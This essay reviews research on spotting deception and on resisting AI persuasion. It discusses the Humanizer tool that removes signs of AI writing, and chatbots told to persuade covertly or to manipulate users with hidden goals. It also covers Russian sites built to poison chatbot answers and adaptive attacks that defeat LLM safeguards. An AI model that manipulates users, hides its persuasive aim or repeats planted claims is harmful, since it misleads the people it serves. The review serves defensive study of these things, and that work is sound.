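The program had classified about 1% of .com pages as AI-written even before ChatGPT existed, so some of its classifications are wrong. The use of typical AI words has levelled off since early 2024, while the share of AI-written pages has more than doubled. This would make sense if a typical AI-written page now contained fewer of those words. Em dashes became much more common, even though they are among the most famous signs and anyone can remove them with search-and-replace.

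Most people who publish AI-written text evidently don't try to disguise it, and many have no reason to. So the signs can remain common on the web and still be of little use against someone who wants to hide that they used AI. The averages include both groups, so they can't show how deceivers behave.

Some software also directly targets the published list. Roth (2026), in *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide*, reports that the developer Siqi Chen made a tool called *Humanizer* by giving Wikipedia's list to Anthropic's Claude. *Humanizer* is a set of instructions for a language model. Version 2.9.1 describes 33 patterns to remove, many with the same words and examples as the Wikipedia guide, and forbids em dashes unless the user's own writing contains them. The AI agent Hermes now includes *Humanizer* by default.

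This is the clearest evidence among the three cases of a reaction to a published sign, because the instructions include the list. It doesn't show that the tool's users are deceivers, since some may just want a less irritating draft. It also doesn't show that the tool fools experienced readers, who may notice patterns the list leaves out.

In their guide to the signs of machine-written text, Wikipedia's editors ask people not to treat the signs as the faults to be fixed, because "that could just make detection harder" while leaving worse problems in the article, such as claims that the cited source doesn't support. In 2026 the guide was still advice, not policy, and Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting unreviewed machine-written pages relied only on the most objective signs.

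One of Humanizer's corrections removes vague attribution, a sign that readers also use to judge honesty. In its sample text, the claim that experts believe a river plays a crucial role in its ecosystem is replaced with only the statement that researchers and conservationists study the river for its unusual characteristics. The tool drops the unsupported claim because Chen instructed it not to invent a source. A deceiver who wants to keep the claim can delete "experts believe" and state it as a fact, which removes the vague attribution without giving the reader anything to check.

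## Do warnings protect people from AI persuaders, and has any persuader been allowed to adapt?

A tool like *Humanizer* can remove suspicious phrases from a message without changing the writer's motive. In 2026, several teams tested whether people resist a chatbot better once they know it may be trying to change their minds. A chatbot is harder to resist than a fixed message because it can answer each objection as it comes up.

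### Warning people about the motive

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave Americans a short warning before they talked with a language model. Participants read that these models can sound confident and persuasive but aren't always accurate or balanced. They also read that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue.

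In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about topics such as denser housing in their neighbourhood, and chose which of two housing charities should receive $100. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. Some learned which side the model would argue for. In both experiments, the model argued against the participant's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

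Across the two experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning that named the model's side reduced it by 3.5 points. The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between the two warnings.

The 48% figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests. In raw points, the pooled reduction was 2.06, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.42, which makes the reduction only about a quarter. This check is rough, because the two averages weight the experiments differently and the 8.42 has a wide margin of error (0.5 to 16.3). The reduction is real by both calculations, but whether it is about half depends on how one combines the results.

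Some of the movement may have been regression to the mean rather than persuasion, because a milder second answer usually counted as moving towards the model's side. This would have happened in both groups, so the comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair. It may understate the benefit of warnings, because no warning could have prevented the regression.

### Does the protection depend on a visible sign?

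Apart from the remark about sounding confident, the warning described what a model might be trying to do and what it might leave out. It didn't mention emotional language. If people resist only when they notice a familiar trick, a persuader that sticks to facts should still persuade them.

The first experiment could help test this, because Orchinik and Rand randomly told the model to use either factual or emotional appeals. They found no significant variation in the warnings' effect across 32 estimates, but only two of those came from this experiment, one for each style. The other 30 came from the second experiment, which did not vary the style, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between factual and emotional appeals.

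*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers randomly divided 1,500 British adults into three groups and showed each group a different notice. Each participant then discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot, which was instructed to lead with evidence, cite specific studies, build a logical case, avoid emotional appeals and never reveal that it was trying to persuade.

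| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying the chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Learning the chatbot's goal halved its persuasive effect. People who knew the goal reported looking harder for flaws and arguing back more in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were persuaded less.

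A warning can therefore protect people even without emotional language for them to spot. But the notice did describe the chatbot's method, including that it would present facts and expert opinions. People who expect statistics may be less guarded against a moving story. Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced persuasion without describing such a method, so the description was probably not essential.

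A deceiver has no reason to publish its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that a notice like theirs depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A general warning doesn't need the persuader's cooperation, which is a large advantage if it works nearly as well as such a notice.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that people may get used to the notices. If the difference between warned and unwarned people shrank, it could mean either that people had stopped reading the warnings or that everyone had learned what the warnings teach and no longer needed them.

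### A longer lesson

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a language model in training, using a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic. Players predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal information.

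Of the 274 American participants, 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money for no particular cause, and one helped people book a hotel while steering them towards certain "featured" choices. Participants knew they would not lose real money.

The tutorial reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself fell by less. Without the tutorial, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause, and a 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%. The margin of error is wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

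It is unclear why the tutorial worked. Participants rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards, but this did not explain their resistance to persuasion. Lower trust in AI did not explain it either, since trust fell by about the same amount in both groups.

### Labelling the tactics

The largest reduction came from an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as nudging someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

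About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the motive it might serve.

Without the interface, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Most people did not challenge the chatbot's motives. Of the 1,927 messages they wrote, 40.5% showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% questioned what the chatbot was trying to do.

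This is weaker evidence for teaching people to recognise surface signs than it looks, because the interface revealed the chatbot's motives as well as its tactics. Only the opening notice resembles the warnings in the other experiments. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so the tags may have provided much of the protection or very little.

The tags were also unrealistically accurate. They displayed the tactic and hidden motive the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply, which no real manipulator would reveal. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model doing the same job scored 0.01 to 0.11 against the researchers, so they abandoned the attempt.

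### What does a persuader lose by staying calm?

In political arguments, leaving out emotional language seems to cost a persuader little or nothing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and the researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Recasting the issue in moral terms was less effective than that simple instruction.

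Models were more persuasive when they made more claims that someone could check. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 percentage points of extra persuasion. But the models most able to use this strategy became less accurate when they did:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
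| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs out of good ones.

These persuaders already show many of the signs of honesty that public guides tell readers to look for. Their arguments are calm and detailed, and they cite specific studies instead of writing "experts say". The models didn't need to be taught the guides' advice, because the same features also persuade people. A reader who looks for emotional language or vague sourcing may find neither, and can only discover the false claims by checking them.

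In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models that used this style also changed opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 5.6 points more than members of the public selected for their skill.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what a persuader loses by dropping manipulative language. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Another had the same goal without those instructions, and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone.

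In conversations about public policy, the manipulative version of the model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, though the model may have used them when its other arguments were failing.

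On other subjects, though, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing views about how to invest and at reversing their preference between two food supplements. A fraudulent financial adviser might therefore lose more persuasive power by dropping the tactics than a political campaigner would.

A persuader who needs people to act may also lose more than one who only needs them to agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and conversation styles. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition.

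None of these experiments varied confidence separately from other features of the language. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' most successful strategy, which told the model to present information "clearly and authoritatively". Its success is therefore evidence about a calm but confident persuader. A persuader may lose more influence by giving up overconfidence than by giving up emotion, since confident human advisers tend to be influential when nobody checks their record.

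### Deceptive explanations

Most of these experiments concerned political opinions, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used headlines and trivia that were either true or false. Each of the 1,192 American participants rated 20 statements, saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations by GPT-3.

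The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so tone would have given readers little help in telling them apart. Explanations whose reasoning failed to support their conclusion were less believable, so checking the logic offered some protection.

The deceptive explanations may have had an easier task, because if people already lean towards the right answer, an honest explanation can't change their beliefs much. One of the paper's examples also appears to be mislabelled. It treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. A single mistake would barely affect the overall result, but it gives some reason to doubt the other labels.

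### Resisting persuasion or judging better?

A person who resists every persuader will resist the deceptive ones, but has not become better at discrimination. Suppose that an honest chatbot moves people 12 points towards the truth and a deceptive one moves them 12 points away from it, and that a warning halves both effects:

| Share of chatbots that are honest | Average movement without a warning | Average movement with a warning |
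|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.2 points towards the truth | 3.6 points towards the truth |
| 20% | 7.2 points away from the truth | 3.6 points away from the truth |

The same warning harms people when most chatbots are honest and helps them when most are deceptive. To make people better at telling the two apart, it would have to reduce the influence of deceptive chatbots more than that of honest ones.

The political experiments could not measure whether warnings protect people from being misled. Whether the United States should raise the minimum wage is partly a question of values, and even on more factual questions, nobody scored participants' answers for accuracy. Someone whose opinion changed less after a warning may have resisted a misleading argument or ignored a good one.

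Orchinik and Rand report that their warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. This is some evidence against a broad loss of trust. But a person can trust AI in general and still dismiss an honest chatbot after reading a warning, and the experiments included no honest chatbot for comparison. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion. Such an effect could matter, because other experiments have found that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories.

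Smith and colleagues' experiment has the same gap, since both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot. An interface with perfect information would have tagged few of an honest chatbot's replies, but a real detector that performed close to chance would tag honest replies too, and might lead people to distrust good advice.

Fan and colleagues included a charitable request, and the tutorial seemed to make people less likely to agree to that too. They accept that the tutorial built a general resistance to persuasion, but they also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more to the charity than those who hadn't ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is weak evidence of discernment, because the tutorial also affected who agreed to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other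 ways.

Their other sign of discernment is even less convincing. People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, although it was quietly favouring certain hotels. Fan and colleagues find the higher ratings encouraging because they class hotel recommendation as ethical persuasion. But when they had GPT-4o classify the persuasion strategies in the chatbot's sentences, biased information and claims of scarcity were the most common.

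### No persuader prepared for the defence

In all four tests of a defence, the persuader started with the same instructions whether or not the person had any protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell the chatbot which notice each participant had seen, so that only the notice would differ between groups. Neither Orchinik and Rand's paper nor its supplement describes a condition in which the model was told about the warning. Fan and colleagues also kept their chatbots' instructions constant.

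A participant could still mention a warning during the conversation, and the chatbot could reply. But the chatbot could not plan for the warning in advance or learn from earlier participants who had resisted.

Smith and colleagues' chatbot had instructions to back off when people resisted, whereas a determined manipulator would more likely try a different approach. If the tags encouraged people to push back, part of the 78% reduction may have come from the chatbot backing off in response.

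A search found no experiments in which an AI persuader had information about the defence people had learned, or was trained against people who had learned it. The available results therefore show how well these defences work against persuaders that have not adapted to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to training a persuader that had adapted to a defence. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made the openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. But the people in those conversations had received no warning. The same method could produce an adapted persuader if the researchers used conversations with people who had learned a defence.

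Tactic labels would probably be easier for an adapted persuader to defeat than warnings about motive. It could avoid the 17 tactics that the interface labels, and a user who saw no labels might then trust it more. It can't drop its motive as easily, but it can try to look balanced, perhaps by admitting that AI can be biased and then giving a few weak arguments for the other side. It is unknown how well this would work on people who have read a warning.

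An AI persuader could also hide its purpose by raising the subject only occasionally, during ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a similar approach. The researchers recruited 3,160 people and let them use a chatbot normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly promoted universal basic income to some of them, and their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

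The researchers' explanation is that chatbots persuade well once a suitable conversation begins, but such conversations seldom arise naturally. A persuader that waits for an opening may avoid suspicion but get few chances to persuade. But the experiment covered one policy that few people were thinking about, whereas a fraudster can choose a subject the victim already wants to discuss.

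## What can people do besides watching for signs, and how should a defence be tested?

Deceivers can adapt to warning signs because they write the messages that readers inspect. Other defences depend on things deceivers control less easily, such as what other people publish about a source or what an interviewer will ask next. But deceivers can learn about these defences too, so we should ask how deceivers would respond to each one.

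### Checking what others say about a source

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page almost at once to find out what other sites say about whoever is behind it. The term comes from research by Wineburg and McGrew (2017). For *Lateral Reading*, they watched 45 people evaluate live websites: ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used a website about the minimum wage. Its stated owner was a nonprofit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both.

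| Result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for describing the splinter group (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Traced the wage website to the lobbying firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who traced it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact checkers left the splinter group's page after 32 seconds on average. Eight of the ten historians also left, after 88 seconds on average, but nine of the 25 students never did. Seven of the ten historians commented on the page's references and took them as a reason to trust it. Of the students, 60% judged the splinter group more reliable than the Academy. They liked its logo, its scientific abstract and its .org address, the kind of address that Mayo Clinic's guide associates with reliable sites.

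Wineburg and McGrew argue that checklists draw attention to the features a website's owner can most easily manipulate. Anyone can name an author, add a list of references and fix typos. They suggest that checklists could even make students more vulnerable to scams, but their experiment doesn't test this because they didn't give anyone a checklist. The fact checkers also knew much more about online sources than the students did, so their method may not explain all of their success. Participants were scored on finding out who was behind a website, which isn't the same as judging whether its claims are true.

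Trials of teaching lateral reading are better evidence that the method itself helps. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a randomised trial across an urban school district, students who were taught it became significantly better at judging online sources. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of ways to teach people to evaluate sources. The average effect was g = 0.42, and the 14 studies of lateral reading had the largest average effect, g = 0.55.

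These figures are probably too high. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects lowers the overall average to 0.36. One of Fendt and colleagues' own checks also suggests publication bias, although they consider it unlikely. About half of the published results were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% of all the results researchers obtained. The lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29).

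*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment with 1,336 people. Participants who learned to look for signs in the content, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned lateral reading, which means consulting outside sources, believed true news more and false news less. Lateral reading can therefore help people tell true news from false, rather than only making them more suspicious of all news.

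The benefit may not last, though. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Lessons in lateral reading and in searching for specific claims produced small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer did detectably better than the control group.

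### Websites built for people who check

A deceiver who expects readers to search can prepare what they will find. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians looked up the minimum wage website and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to the website.

Some propagandists plan to do this on a large scale. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that runs influence campaigns. The company planned news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites resembling Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. It proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone. It created at least three reference sites aimed at Armenia, which the hosting provider later blocked.

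Planted sources work best on subjects that reliable sites don't cover, known as data voids. In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. When a false story is only a day old, there may be nothing published against it yet, and searching for the words in its headline tends to turn up other sites that repeat them.

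Asking a chatbot instead doesn't avoid the problem, because many chatbots search the same web. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten of the 128 answers counted. Those subjects were chosen to expose the weakness, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary questions. In a study by the think tank Demos, described in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported claims by a Russian propaganda organisation, and 52% explicitly refuted them.

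Lateral reading makes deception harder, because building fake websites still takes more work than deleting an emotional adjective, and a hosting company can take the sites down. But one network of fake sites can support thousands of messages, and language models have made the pages easy to write. Readers can count independent sources rather than pages, since five websites with the same owner are one source. To do this, they have to find out who owns the websites, which the owner will try to hide.

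Lateral reading is also less effective when judging a claim requires expertise. It can reveal that a drug company paid for a clinical trial, but not whether the trial's statistics are sound. If two professors with good reputations disagree, a reader can look for the view of most specialists, but a new question may not have a majority view yet. A deceiver with enough money can also hire a real expert, whose credentials a search will confirm.

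### Asking questions a liar can't prepare for

In active questioning, an interviewer chooses questions that liars should find harder to answer than honest people do. Liars often prepare for interviews, but Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verbal Lie Detection* that the interviewer can mix questions a liar will expect with unexpected ones, such as questions about where people and objects were in a room or how the speaker planned the day. Suppose two people falsely claim to have had dinner together. They will have agreed on what they ate, but perhaps not on which of them sat nearer the door. Two people who really had dinner together can try to remember where they sat.

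Unexpected questions are part of the "cognitive approach", which also includes asking people to tell their story in reverse order. In the meta-analysis *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) found that people who judged such interviews were right 60% of the time. After correction for publication bias, this fell to 55%, with a margin of error from 49% to 61%. That is about the same as the 54% for ordinary lie detection, and it may be no better than guessing.

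Judges who knew which signs to look for in these interviews were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. But the 76% isn't corrected for publication bias, and Mac Giolla and Luke point out that researchers have hardly studied how liars might counter the techniques. If informed judges succeed by looking for detail or complications, coached liars may be able to supply them.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, reanalysed an earlier review and found that the new techniques had a much smaller advantage over ordinary interviews than the review had reported. The people judging ordinary interviews had done unusually badly, which made the new techniques look better, and the strongest results came from the least reliable data.

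### Holding back the evidence

An interviewer who already has some evidence can use it to test the speaker's account. This is called the strategic use of evidence. Vrij and colleagues illustrate it with a suspect whom a camera recorded collecting a package from a deposit box at a railway station. The interviewer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Ask for a full account of the day without mentioning the camera.
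2. Say only that there is information about a recent visit to the station.
3. Reveal more precise evidence step by step, ending with the footage and the time.

An innocent traveller has no reason to leave out the station, but a guilty one may avoid mentioning it, or contradict the footage by denying having gone there. If the suspect then changes the story to fit each new piece of evidence, the later versions will also contradict the earlier ones.

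Across eight studies, liars' statements fitted the evidence less well than truth-tellers' did (d = 1.06). If half of the suspects were lying, a judge using this sign alone with the best cut-off would be right about 70% of the time. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) confirms that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when interviewers reveal it late or gradually, although small studies may have exaggerated some of the effects. Waiting to reveal the evidence doesn't seem to harm rapport, which timing did not affect in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024).

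*Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) tested what happens when liars know about this method. Some mock suspects learned which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Informed guilty suspects were more forthcoming than uninformed ones, but less forthcoming than innocent suspects.

That may be because a suspect who knows the method still doesn't know what evidence the police have. Suppose a thief went to a station, a bank and a café, and the police have footage from only one of them. If he denies going to any of them, he contradicts the footage. If he admits going to all three, he tells the police about two places they may not have known to investigate. His best option is an innocent explanation for all three visits, and a well-prepared thief may have one.

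Neither strategic use of evidence nor unexpected questions can help someone reading an anonymous post. The first method requires evidence, and honest people sometimes forget that they went to a station, which can make them look deceptive. Unexpected questions become easier to anticipate each time an interviewer reuses them. In a text interview, a liar could also ask a language model to invent a seating plan and keep it consistent, so the advantage of these questions probably depends on making people answer in person.

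### Keeping signs secret or changing them

An insurer could teach its staff a warning sign without telling customers. The rewriting experiments suggest this would help, since lies rewritten to fool a classifier still seemed less detailed to people.

Hiding a rule can also make it less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues studied people who have to guess a rule from past decisions. They call the difference in error between a hidden rule and a public one the "price of opacity". The earlier example of an interviewer who counts details shows how it arises. Honest people normally gave 12 details and liars gave 4, each extra detail took one unit of effort, and being believed was worth 10 units.

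| Cut-off | If everyone knows it | If nobody knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 details | Liars add 4 details and pass | Only honest people pass |
| 15 details | Only honest people pass, after adding 3 details | Nobody passes |

The cut-off of 8 works only while it stays secret. The cut-off of 15 takes gaming into account, but it works only if honest people know how much to say. An interviewer will choose the wrong cut-off if they mistakenly believe that liars don't know the rule or that honest people do.

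Changing the signs makes faking less worthwhile. Suppose an insurer has five equally good signs and picks one at random for each claim. A liar who fakes one sign has a one in five chance of picking the right one, so if being believed is worth 10, faking that sign is worth 2 on average. If it costs 3, the liar won't bother, though it would have been worthwhile if the insurer always used the same sign. If each sign costs 1, the liar will fake all five. A language model can make faking almost free, and few insurers have five good signs.

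Signs also become harder to keep secret as more people learn them. If each person who knows a sign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on to a deceiver, a team of 20 interviewers has about a 2% chance of leaking it, and a company that teaches it to 10,000 employees is almost certain to. A public campaign can't keep its signs secret, because it has to reach everyone, including deceivers. It can change its advice from time to time, but deceivers will get each new version when everyone else does, and may read it more carefully.

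Even without a leak, a fraudster who submits many claims can learn from which ones succeed. But a claimant whom the insurer wrongly rejects will struggle to appeal against a rule that nobody will explain.

### Holding sources accountable

Readers can also give more weight to people who will suffer if they lie. This requires three things, any of which a deceiver can attack: a source with a stable identity, a record that others can check, and some penalty for deception, such as losing customers or going to court.

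A deceiver's simplest response is to abandon an identity once people stop trusting it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can freely start again under a new name, a community can't do much better than to treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have proved themselves. An entry fee would make new names expensive, but it would exclude honest people who couldn't afford it.

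A good record is worth protecting only if it brings in more than a lie would. Resnick and colleagues, in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), had an established dealer sell matching sets of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they saw the established name. This premium is a reason to keep selling honestly, but it is not enough to stop a dealer who can take $50,000 in payments and disappear. A patient deceiver may build a good record in order to do this.

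Deceivers can also borrow someone else's identity. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian disinformation imitating trusted news outlets increased by 850% in a year. A reader who trusts an outlet's record needs to confirm that the article comes from that outlet, for instance by finding it on the outlet's own website. The lobbying firm behind the minimum wage website instead created an institute with a respectable name, so that any loss of trust would fall on the institute and not on the firm's clients.

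Penalties matter little to deceivers whom a court can't reach. The United States, Britain and the European Union had all imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency, yet its internal documents include material from 2026. A penalty can also fail to reduce a source's audience. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), people can still encounter a sanctioned outlet's claims in chatbot answers. Some honest people also have good reasons to hide their identity. An employee who reports a dangerous factory may lose her job if she signs the report, so readers who believe only named sources will miss some important truths.

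### A fair test of a defence

Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent will learn how a defence works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, which users can change, needs to be secret. A public list of warning signs has no equivalent of a key, because deceivers can read all of it. Strategic use of evidence comes close to Kerckhoffs's ideal, since anyone can read about the method but the suspect doesn't know what evidence the police have.

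Testing a defence against opponents who know how it works can give a very different result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences meant to stop people from making language models misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time.

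Most of the experiments on deception described so far varied what the judges knew or what the deceivers knew, but not both. Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues, in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, told half of 120 interviewees how to resist an interview technique. A test of a defence for readers should vary both sides at random:

- Judges either take the lesson or spend the same time on a placebo lesson about something unrelated to deception.
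- Deceivers either know nothing about the lesson, read it, or read it and practise against judges who have taken it.
- Every judge sees honest messages as well as deceptive ones, without learning how many of each there are.

Here are invented results for such a test. The honest messages are the same throughout.

| Messages that judges reject | Untrained judges | Trained judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lies by deceivers who know nothing about the lesson | 45% | 65% |
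| Lies by deceivers who have read it | 45% | 55% |
| Lies by deceivers who have read it and practised | 45% | 50% |
| Honest messages | 35% | 45% |

Trained judges catch more lies than untrained judges in every row, so a test that used only lies would make the lesson look successful. But trained judges also reject 10 percentage points more of the honest messages. This cancels out the extra lies they catch when deceivers have read the lesson. When deceivers have practised, trained judges are worse than untrained judges at telling lies from truths.

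A researcher can measure how much validity the signs have lost by comparing the rows for lies. Trained judges catch 65% of lies from ignorant deceivers and 50% from practised ones, a drop of 15 points. Untrained judges show no drop, so practice didn't simply make the lies more convincing. If untrained judges had dropped by 5 points, the researcher should attribute only 10 of the 15 points to the signs. Counting the signs in the messages would check this directly.

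Researchers can measure general suspicion by comparing how often trained and untrained judges reject the same honest messages, then checking whether the rejection rate for lies rose by a similar amount. Judges should also rate each message on a scale so that researchers can calculate the AUC.

The untrained judges can also show whether avoiding the signs made the lies less persuasive. If it did, they would believe the practised lies less often than the original ones.

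A test of a defence should let deceivers practise under realistic conditions. They should earn money for each judge they fool, see the verdicts on earlier attempts, and have access to a language model, as real deceivers do. New judges should assess the final messages. Some honest speakers should read the lesson too, since coaching raised truth-tellers' scores as well as liars'. The experiment also needs many judges, because detecting a change in the benefit of training takes about four times as many as detecting a benefit of the same size. It should include many deceivers, because a few unusual ones could distort the result.

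The same design can test the alternatives to warning signs if deceivers have the freedom they would have in practice. In a test of lateral reading, deceivers should be able to publish supporting websites, but only on a closed copy of the web so that the public doesn't find them. In a test of unexpected questions, they should know what kinds of question to expect but not the exact wording. To test a secret sign, a researcher would need to measure how well it works before and after it leaks.
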